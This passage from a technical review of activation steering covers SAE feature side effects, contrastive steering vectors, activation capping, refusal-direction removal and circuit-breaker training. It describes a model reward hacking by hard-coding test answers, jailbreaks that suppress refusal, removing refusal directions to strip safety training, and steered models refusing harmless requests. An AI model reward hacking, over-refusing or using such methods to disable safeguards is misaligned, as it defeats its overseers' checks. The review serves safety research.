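Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict those wider effects. Duan took 300 features in each of four models and added each feature's direction to the activation at the last token. Duan then measured consistency, meaning how similar the change in the output scores was across contexts, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the changes always lie along the same line. Duan also measured how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect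 on the output.

Duan then trained a simple statistical model to predict these measures from information available without any intervention, including how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and how widely its direction affects the output scores. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of later features disturbed was 0.56 in GPT-2-small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B (1 would be a perfect ranking). Predictions based only on how often or how strongly a feature was active did worse.

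In a more practical test, Duan ranked features that the statistical model had not trained on, then compared 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking on new text to see whether the predictions could pick out cleaner features.

| Model | Consistency, predicted clean vs. messy | Later features disturbed per unit of effect, predicted clean vs. messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 vs. 0.538 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 |
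| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs. 0.803 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs. 0.214 | 0.43 vs. 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs. 0.212 | 0.21 vs. 0.28 |

In Llama, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features, but their effects were not reliably more consistent. In Pythia, their effects were more consistent, but they did not clearly disturb fewer later features. GPT-2 was the only model where they did better on both measures, and Gemma's small gain may partly reflect differences in how strongly the features affected the output. The most useful predictor also varied between models, so a researcher would have to measure side effects and fit a new predictor for each model and SAE.

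Even the features predicted to be clean in Gemma and Llama had consistency scores of only about 0.2, so their effects varied greatly with context. Screening can help researchers avoid some bad features, but it cannot find a clean one if the SAE has none. Duan also tested small additions rather than ablations and counted disturbed features rather than wrong answers, so a feature that scored well could still lower a model's accuracy on school mathematics, the kind of damage O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 Mini.

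## Steering activations along a direction

Much of the research on steering uses directions that don't come from SAE features. A researcher can compute a vector v directly from examples of a behavior and add a multiple of it, a·v, to the activations. The researcher has to decide how to estimate v, which layer and tokens to change, how large to make a, and whether to add the vector all the time or only under some condition. Each choice affects how much of the failure the intervention corrects and what else it changes.

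### Estimating the vector

The most common method is to subtract averages, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular version called contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Each example is a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behavior. The researchers record the activation at the answer letter for each answer, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over all examples to get the steering vector. They assign the letters at random so that the vector does not simply represent "A".

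The choice of what to subtract matters a lot. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Qwen3.5-27B from reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. Some tests in their programming tasks were faulty, and the model could pass them only by cheating, such as by hard-coding the expected answers. The researchers computed one direction from passages where the model hacked and another from passages where it declined to, comparing each passage with the rest of its transcript.

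The directions for hacking and for honestly declining had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds of passage occur when the model stops deliberating and acts. Pushing against the hacking direction alone could therefore also have discouraged the model from honestly declining. Meek and colleagues scaled both directions to length one and subtracted the declining direction from the hacking direction, which removes the part they share.

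The main alternative is to train the vector by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. Meek and colleagues paired 108 hacking passages with short honest versions, then adjusted the vector to make the honest versions more likely and the hacking less likely. They stopped optimizing on each piece of text once its loss reached a target, because pushing a few examples too far could have made the model incoherent. Hewitt (2026) argues in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that vectors trained this way steer better than averages do and preserve more of the output's quality.

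Neither method works well with the wrong examples. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports attempts to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone trying to remove an unknown backdoor would not have the trigger.

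Researchers can also build a vector from a few words related to a concept, without any examples. Makwana (2026) did this with the small model Qwen3-1.7B in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*. The method worked well for simple behaviors, such as writing in capitals, but was brittle for behaviors that are hard to capture in a few words. These probably include most of the behaviors a company would want to fix.

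### Choosing the layer, tokens and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one was nearly the same for many behaviors. The layer chosen this way need not be where the failure arises, and Hase and colleagues' results on editing facts suggest that it often won't be.

Tan and colleagues changed activations only at the last token, while others change them at every token of the answer or of the whole conversation. Steering at more tokens increases the vector's influence but also the risk of damage, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they clamped a refusal feature everywhere.

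The same strength can have very different effects in different layers, because activations vary in size. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports the size of the push relative to r, the average length of the activations at that layer:

η = |a|·‖v‖ / r

If the steering vector has length 3 and the coefficient a is 2, steering adds a vector of length 6. That is 10% of the activation's length if that length is 60, but 30% if it is 20.

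In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) plotted how behavior changes as the push grows. They asked models to play 275 roles, such as a bard or a consultant, and averaged the models' activations. They then subtracted this average from the average for ordinary responses as an AI assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, points toward ordinary assistant behavior.

Steering three models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to take on other identities. Researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it said it was Qwen. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. With more, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose under extreme steering. Steering may have no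 effect when weak, the intended effect when stronger, and an unwanted one when stronger still.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains why models lose ability when steered strongly by assuming that training confines activations to a limited region. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so a large enough push in either direction takes it outside this region, where later layers may no longer process it properly. This fits Anthropic's finding that strong steering sharply reduced Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy.

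Raj tested whether researchers can find a steering strength that works without doing too much damage. The experiment covered seven behaviors, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behavior and each direction of steering, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a limit, after allowing for sampling error. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions.

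With a limit of one percentage point on lost accuracy, only 37.5% of the settings both changed the behavior as intended and stayed within the limit on the new questions. That share rose to 72.7% with a three-point limit and 76.8% with a five-point limit. The effects on behavior carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the original and new questions, so most of the failures probably came from losing too much accuracy.

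A one-point limit is strict when the test uses at most 1,500 questions per benchmark. A setting that corrected 3% of the answers and broke another 3% could fail because of sampling error alone. But settings that passed could still damage abilities the three benchmarks did not cover, and their effects did not always carry over to free-form answers. Harabor and colleagues similarly warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to what a steered model writes.

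### Inputs on which steering backfires

An intervention with a good average effect can still make many individual cases worse. Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 sets of questions, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how much higher the model scored the answer that showed the behavior than the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means steering worked as intended on that question, and a negative slope means it had the opposite effect.

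Steering backfired on almost half the questions in several of the sets. If the slope were 2 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average would be 0.5, which would look like a success. A code patch that helped in half the cases and did harm in the rest would be unacceptable for most purposes.

The format of the answers caused part of the problem. Some vectors, for example, worked better when the answer showing the behavior was "B" or "Yes", even though the researchers had balanced the training examples. In many sets, though, most of the variation remained unexplained.

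When the researchers also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, the vectors usually still worked, but somewhat less well. The vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, although the correlation was weak. That tendency is a disadvantage for a fix, which is meant to make a model do something it does not already do.

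Both models are very old, but later work points to a cause that could affect newer ones too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences being averaged point in similar directions. Suppose half the pairs of answers differ by (2, 0, 0) and the other half by (−1, 0, 0). The average is (0.5, 0, 0), so adding it moves activations for the second half the wrong way.

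Raj's more recent results do not contradict this, because the correlation of 0.945 is between averages over sets of questions. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, still treats as unexplained why the same vector works on one input and fails on another.

### Changes to other behaviors

Raj also steered the models toward one behavior while measuring the others. Steering toward one behavior tended to change another more when their directions were more similar, but the relationship was modest, so similarity between directions is only a rough guide to side effects.

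The steering vectors worked much better than random vectors of the same length and better than vectors computed from examples with shuffled labels, so the effects were specific to those vectors and not just the result of disrupting the models. A specific effect can still include unwanted changes. For example, when Anthropic strengthened a feature for anti-abortion views, the model gave more anti-immigration answers.

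The target behavior may itself involve more than one direction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models on questionnaires about risk-taking and on tasks that involved risk. They tried nine ways of computing the steering vector and used the same steering strength in both settings. Largely separate directions controlled what the models said about their risk-taking and what they did. A company that tested a correction by asking the model about itself could therefore wrongly conclude that the model's behavior had changed.

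### One direction for four tasks

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. In Olah's formulation, which Hewitt quotes, a model represents a stronger concept by going further along its direction and represents two concepts together by adding their vectors. Hewitt found counterexamples to both claims.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single direction v for four tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, with a different strength for each. Training made the desired responses more likely while limiting how much the model's output probabilities changed. Adding a₁v steered the model toward only the first task, adding a₂v toward only the second, and so on. The strength therefore affected which behavior the model produced, not only how intense it was.

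In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task instead of a combination of the first two.

A toy example shows how the first result is possible. Suppose that three neurons respond to how far an activation extends along v, and together they add

max(0, a − 1) − 2·max(0, a − 2) + max(0, a − 3)

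to the score for some behavior. This equals zero up to a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and falls back to zero at a = 3, where it stays. Four groups of neurons like this, each responding to a different range of strengths, could produce four behaviors along one direction.

A neuron that responds to the combination of v₁ and v₂ is enough to produce the second result. Let x and y be the amounts of v₁ and v₂ present. A neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 0 when one of them is 1 and the other is 0, and outputs 1 when both are 1. It could then raise the score for the third task and lower the scores for the other two. Hewitt's models may not work exactly this way, but an ordinary MLP block has the components to do it.

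One objection is that trained vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent can search through vectors that ordinary text would never produce, so the vectors it finds might be little evidence about directions computed from real activations. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to consider averages or SAE directions more natural. Averages of activations in spaces with thousands of dimensions are strange objects too, and trained vectors steer better. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

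In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. So steering vectors do not generally match the SAE features that are supposed to represent the same concepts, although unreliable SAE features could also explain the mismatch.

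Hewitt's reply is reasonable, but it does not show that vectors computed from averages often behave like the ones in these experiments, which Hewitt deliberately trained to behave that way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The Assistant Axis, which is computed from averages, is a milder example. A moderate push along it produced ordinary human characters, while a strong one produced mystical prose.

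A test of steering a model at one strength may not predict what happens at another, and two corrections that work separately need to be tested together. Two code patches can also conflict, but programmers can read both to find out why.

### Vectors taken from single neurons

The objection about unnatural vectors applies less to neurons, because the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream is already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the words that each neuron's output promotes. The method therefore needed no further training or labeled examples.

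Steering this way takes less work and is easier to inspect, because a researcher can see when the model itself uses the vector. The choice of layer may also matter less, since Shone and Dunlap found in their companion article that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The sign of the activation still matters. The neuron that adds "John" for both the Gospel author and the password cracker does so only with negative activations, so a researcher would have to reverse its vector to promote "John".

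Constant steering also adds the neuron's vector everywhere, whereas the model normally adds it only in contexts that activate the neuron. With the "John" neuron, this could promote the name on tokens unrelated to anyone called John. A neuron's vector is therefore not a precise fix, even when it is as effective as trained vectors.

### Keeping a direction within its normal range

A condition can prevent some of this unnecessary interference. Lu and colleagues' method, activation capping, changes an activation only if its component along a direction goes past a threshold τ. To enforce a minimum, the formula is

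h' = h + max(0, τ − v·h)v

and to enforce a maximum, it is

h' = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

where v has length one. The table compares these operations with constant steering and with removing the direction. Each entry is the component along v afterward.

| Component before | Steering with a = −3 | Removal | Maximum of 5 | Minimum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
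| 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

A maximum of 5 has the same effect as steering on the activation that extends too far, but it leaves the other two alone.

The strength of a push along a fixed direction v can also depend linearly on the current activation h, as ZhiW (2026) describes in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. The simplest form is h' = h + (s·h)v, where a second vector s determines how hard to push. Removing a direction is the special case where s = −v.

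Lu and colleagues kept activations above a minimum along the Assistant Axis to stop models from drifting away from their usual character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that character when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Harmful answers were more common after drift, though the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). Playing an angel took a model about as far from the assistant as playing a demon did, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A limit based on this distance would therefore restrict both roles.

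The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of a large collection of responses, which was close to the average for the model's ordinary assistant responses. They enforced it on every token. They had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects, so they capped eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

In a test on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a harmful persona, capping activations reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved the scores slightly. This is a much better result than clamping Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature, which damaged performance.

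Capping still leaves many jailbreaks working. They succeeded 65–89% of the time before capping, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26–35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of test they used to measure the result, so capping may work less well on new jailbreaks and benchmarks. Raj's experiment shows why a separate test matters.

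The researchers did test the chosen setting on several simulated conversations, replaying the same user messages with and without capping. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, and Qwen encouraged this belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, Qwen answered more cautiously. In another, Llama failed to recognize a user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped model identified the distress and suggested reaching out to other people. These examples are encouraging but too few to estimate how often capping would help.

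Capping may also interfere more often than one would expect from its conditional formula. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around their average, a minimum near that average would alter roughly half of them, though often only slightly. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant, so the cap could make such writing blander. This could happen without affecting any of the benchmark scores, because the benchmarks did not measure creative writing.

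The right threshold also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. If a model's activations during normal responses in another language fall below the English minimum, capping would constantly shift them, even when nothing was wrong.

Meek and colleagues tried to reduce reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B by capping activations along the hacking direction. They had noticed that activations often seemed to spike along this direction shortly before a hack, and a cap suits such spikes better than a constant push does. They applied the cap at one layer, and only to tokens the model generated while reasoning. This and their other conditional interventions significantly reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of coherence or capability, and vectors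 from programming tasks also reduced it in other domains. This is some of the better evidence that conditional steering can work in realistic use, because the model is much newer than most of those in steering research and its tasks ran for up to 120 turns.

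## What removing the refusal direction shows

Most of the interventions so far changed only part of the behavior they targeted. Refusal is the best-known exception. Companies put chat models through several rounds of training, partly to make them decline harmful requests, yet Arditi and colleagues switched off most refusals by removing a single direction from a model's activations. A trained behavior can evidently depend on something small and easy to find, though researchers who find it may still not know how to correct the behavior.

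### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. All are very old by late-2026 standards. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing one direction from each model largely stopped the refusals. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate, for example, fell from 95% to 1%.

The researchers counted any reply with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. That count doesn't show whether the other replies were harmful, so they also had a second model judge safety. By that measure, removing the direction cut Llama's share of safe replies from 97% to 15%. Some of the altered model's safe replies were harmless answers rather than refusals. For example, when a user asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the altered 70-billion-parameter version explained that the Earth is round.

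Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that this could be "dangerous and potentially harmful", and it called a request for a list of verbs illegal and unethical.

Removing the direction did more than block certain phrases, since the altered Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked for one. But in Llama 2, the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. On another set of 159 harmful requests, three altered Llama 2 models gave harmful replies 61–80% of the time without a system prompt, but only 4–23% of the time with their default one, which tells them to avoid harmful content. Llama 2 could evidently still give safe replies without the direction. The altered Qwen models gave harmful replies 75–84% of the time with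 or without their own system prompt, and Llama 2's prompt made little difference to the two Qwen models that received it.

### Effects on other abilities

The table gives scores before and after removal for six of the models.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.8 → 65.0 | 75.9 → 74.3 | 51.7 → 48.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
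| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |

Most changes in MMLU and GSM8K scores were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost just over a point each on MMLU and a commonsense reasoning test. This is far less damage than O'Brien and colleagues caused by strengthening a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini.

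TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of the benchmark's questions involve conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama 3 8B answered that there was no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The modified model answered that the question was open and suggested reasons for a cover-up. Correcting a false assumption may depend partly on the same direction as refusing, so removing that direction could weaken both.

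These side effects are small partly because the researchers rejected candidate directions that noticeably changed the models' output on harmless requests. The type of intervention also mattered. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction raised the prediction error on the model's own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.213. Pushing the activations away from refusal by a constant amount stopped about as many refusals, but it also shifted the activations on harmless requests and raised the error to 0.441. Fine-tuning the model to comply raised the error to 0.273, so by this measure removing the direction was more precise than further training.

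### A control handle and a fix

A short program shows what this kind of precision does and does not achieve:

```python
def reply(request):
    if seems_harmful(request):
        return refuse()
    return answer(request)
```

Removing the refusal direction is like replacing the condition with `False`, which makes the program answer everything, and adding it is like replacing the condition with `True`, which makes it refuse everything. Both edits are tiny and have predictable effects, but neither corrects a mistake in `seems_harmful`, such as flagging a question about how to kill a frozen computer process because it contains the word "kill".

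A smaller push along the direction has the same problem. Suppose a model refuses whenever its reading along the refusal direction is above 5.

| Request | Original reading | After adding 1.5 | After adding 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 8, refused | 9.5, refused | 10.5, refused |
| Harmful but disguised | 3, answered | 4.5, answered | 5.5, refused |
| Harmless but alarming | 4, answered | 5.5, refused | 6.5, refused |
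| Harmless and ordinary | 1, answered | 2.5, answered | 3.5, answered |

The model's only mistake is answering the disguised request. A constant push shifts every reading by the same amount, so any push large enough to correct this mistake also makes the model refuse the alarming but harmless request, which started with a higher reading. Such a push can help a model that refuses too rarely overall, but a fix for this mistake would have to raise the reading for the disguised request alone. Agarwal and colleagues found the same limit with the sign direction, which controlled whether a model wrote plus or minus but carried no information about which was right.

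### Why so much training produced so simple a switch

A safeguard is shallow if removing one direction can undo it, however much training went into it. Arditi and colleagues examined four models before chat training and found that harmful requests already had higher readings along the refusal direction than harmless ones. Safety training seems to have connected this existing distinction to refusing, which is a smaller change than creating the distinction and may partly explain why the safeguard is shallow.

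The wording of the training examples may also matter. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B, a very small open model, to what the model learned from the first word or so of each refusal. Refusals in training examples often start the same way, which concentrates the learning in a few dimensions. More varied openings could make refusals harder to remove.

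Text in the prompt can also suppress the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues bypassed the model's refusals by adding a meaningless string to harmful requests. Activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, because the attention heads that normally write to this direction attended to the string instead of the request. This result comes from one string in one model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

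### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues did not determine what their direction represents, but suggested that it might be harm or danger. They could not settle this from their averages, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for an accepted harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they were more like those for other accepted requests. The models therefore seem to encode whether a request is harmful at one position and whether to refuse it a few tokens later. *Beyond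 Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that recognizing a harmful request and carrying out the refusal also happen in different layers.

Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they designed a test in which the two should have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

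The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because "No" can also express refusal, so the push could have produced it whatever the model's judgment was. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* with readers, the researchers describe the refusal direction as a fairly shallow trigger for words that express refusal.

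A different comparison supports the separation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared harmless requests that Gemma 2 9B refused with harmless requests that it answered, so harmfulness could not account for the difference. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the usual one, which comes from comparing refused harmful requests with accepted harmless ones. The new direction was somewhat less stable from sample to sample.

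This separation matters for fixing refusals rather than just controlling them. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In the example program, `seems_harmful` would still return the right value, but the program would fail to act on it. A repair could then reconnect that value to the refusal.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness reading to flag dangerous requests. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, their detector was right 75% of the time in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The detector also kept working after fine-tuning had taught the model to accept harmful requests. It is closer to a fix than applying the same push to every request, because its output depends on the request. But it cannot catch a harmful request that the model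 represents as harmless. *HARC* (2026), one of several attempts to train sturdier safeguards, instead uses fine-tuning to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

### More than one direction that works

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They trained a direction so that adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them without changing replies to harmless requests. Across seven models, removing the trained directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 for directions computed from averages. Some of the side effect therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction, but the rest remained even though the training discouraged changes to harmless replies.

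They also found that many directions could control refusal in the same model. All the models they tested had sets of up to five perpendicular directions that controlled refusal both separately and in combination. For example, if b₁ and b₂ are two such directions, then 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ also controls refusal. The combinations became less reliable as the number of directions grew, but larger Qwen 2.5 models supported more directions than smaller ones.

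Removing one direction may still change the reading along a perpendicular one in later layers. For example, if h = (3, 4, 0), v = (1, 0, 0) and r = (0, 1, 0), removing v from h leaves the reading along r at 4. If a later layer adds half the reading along v to the reading along r, the reading along r would normally rise to 5.5, but after the removal it would stay at 4. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect, in which removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers.

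They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, and found several that still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the single direction computed from averages. So even in this small model, refusal has several partly separate mechanisms.

As with Hewitt's trained vectors, gradient descent might find directions that a model never uses. To check, the researchers found text that suppresses one of the independent directions. Adding it to harmful requests got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, so the direction is not purely an artifact of training. The researchers may also have missed other mechanisms, because they trained every direction toward the same set of replies.

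The parts that produce refusal are similarly redundant. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to choose the most relevant 1% of a model's parts to edit. Only 3–6% of the parts chosen by either method were chosen by both, yet editing either set made the model refuse. A small edit that works therefore does not show that the behavior depends on those particular parts.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

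A model may decline a request for reasons other than safety, such as lacking the necessary information or abilities, or being asked about its childhood as if it were human. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, directions computed from different samples of the same kind were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Directions for different kinds typically had similarities of 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

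If each direction had a different effect, one of them might make a model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. The researchers steered Gemma along each of the eleven directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table shows the range of results.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
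| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

At high enough strengths, every direction made the model refuse almost everything. Some did so at lower strengths than others, but none separated harmful from harmless requests. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B gave similar results at high strengths, although one direction had a weaker effect.

Gemma is an imperfect test of this trade-off because it already refused about 94% of harmful requests at the lowest steering strength, so stronger steering could do little except increase refusals of harmless ones. In Llama, weak steering seemed to help slightly, raising overall accuracy from 71% to as much as 77%, which would make sense if the model had been refusing too rarely. But that result is uncertain because the refusal rates in the same table work out to a starting accuracy of only 59%.

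The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it say it did not understand, while the direction for unsupported requests made it say it had no body. Both replies count as refusals but give the wrong reason. These differences were less consistent in Llama and Qwen.

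Shared SAE features may explain why such different directions have such similar effects. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most associated with it in a given layer of Gemma. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. Lists this long may include many barely active features, which would exaggerate the overlap. However, steering with just ten features for each kind led to much the same trade-off.

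Removing directions had less uniform effects. The researchers removed one direction, computed from safety refusals, and tested Gemma on requests it had always refused. Gemma then refused only 0–15% of requests in the seven groups most closely related to safety. It still refused 34–45% in the other four groups, which covered incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests and those that treated the model as human. Removing the direction therefore stopped more than half of the refusals even in those four groups, so its effect was not specific to safety, though it did not account for all refusals.

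The choice of examples used to compute the direction mattered greatly. Steering along a direction computed from requests for hate speech made Gemma refuse everything, but removing that direction stopped only 0.4% of its refusals. Removing any one of the eleven directions stopped at most about 14%. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusals without being necessary for them, so a researcher who tested it only by steering would overestimate its importance.

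Directions computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds did better, stopping 27–46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the size of the mixture. The paper's summary table lists 70–87% for this approach, but its detailed tables list those figures under other ways of choosing the examples. The most effective direction for Gemma stopped 97% of refusals related to safety but only 41% of the others.

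### What remains of the single-direction claim

In the models researchers have tested, removing one well-chosen direction can stop most safety refusals with little effect on general benchmarks. Wollschläger and colleagues obtained similar results with later models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, although in many of these models, especially Qwen 2.5, most candidate directions caused too many side effects.

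Refusal as a whole is now known to depend on more than one direction. Other directions can also control it, models still refuse some requests after the refusal direction is removed, and they represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The refusal direction is better understood as a convenient way to influence several related mechanisms.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the best models of late 2026. The largest model in these experiments had 72 billion parameters, and the later studies of refusal directions used much smaller ones. Joad and colleagues warn that larger models may have richer or more redundant mechanisms. The additional refusal directions in the larger Qwen models support this concern, so removing a single direction may be less effective in a current model.

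## Retraining internal representations to block harmful output

A chat model with its refusal direction removed can write harmful answers because refusal training never took away its ability to write them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to block that ability directly. Their method, representation rerouting, retrains a model so that its activations move away from their usual values when it starts to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. The change is in the weights, so nobody has to alter activations while the model runs. They call the result a circuit breaker, after the electrical safety switch.

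### One loss for harmful text and one for ordinary text

The method needs two collections of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers in many categories, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safety training. The second contains ordinary conversations and requests that sound alarming but are harmless. During training, the model being retrained and a frozen copy of the original process the same text. Let h be the original model's activation at some layer and token, and h' the retrained model's activation at the same place.

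On harmful text, training reduces the rerouting loss:

max(0, cos(h, h')), where cos(h, h') = (h·h') / (‖h‖ ‖h'‖)

On ordinary text, it reduces the retain loss:

‖h − h'‖

The table shows both for h = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

| Retrained activation h' | Cosine with h | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
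| (6, 8, 0) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| (4, −3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4, 0) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The rerouting loss depends only on the activation's direction, so doubling its length does not lower the loss. The loss reaches zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, and turning it further does not reduce the loss. The retain loss penalizes any change in the activation, including a change in length.

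Training minimizes a weighted sum of the rerouting loss and the retain loss. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Llama 3 8B, α was 10 and T was 150, so the rerouting weight fell linearly from 10 to 5 while the retain weight rose from 0 to 5. Starting the retain weight at zero does little harm because the two copies of the model have identical activations at first.

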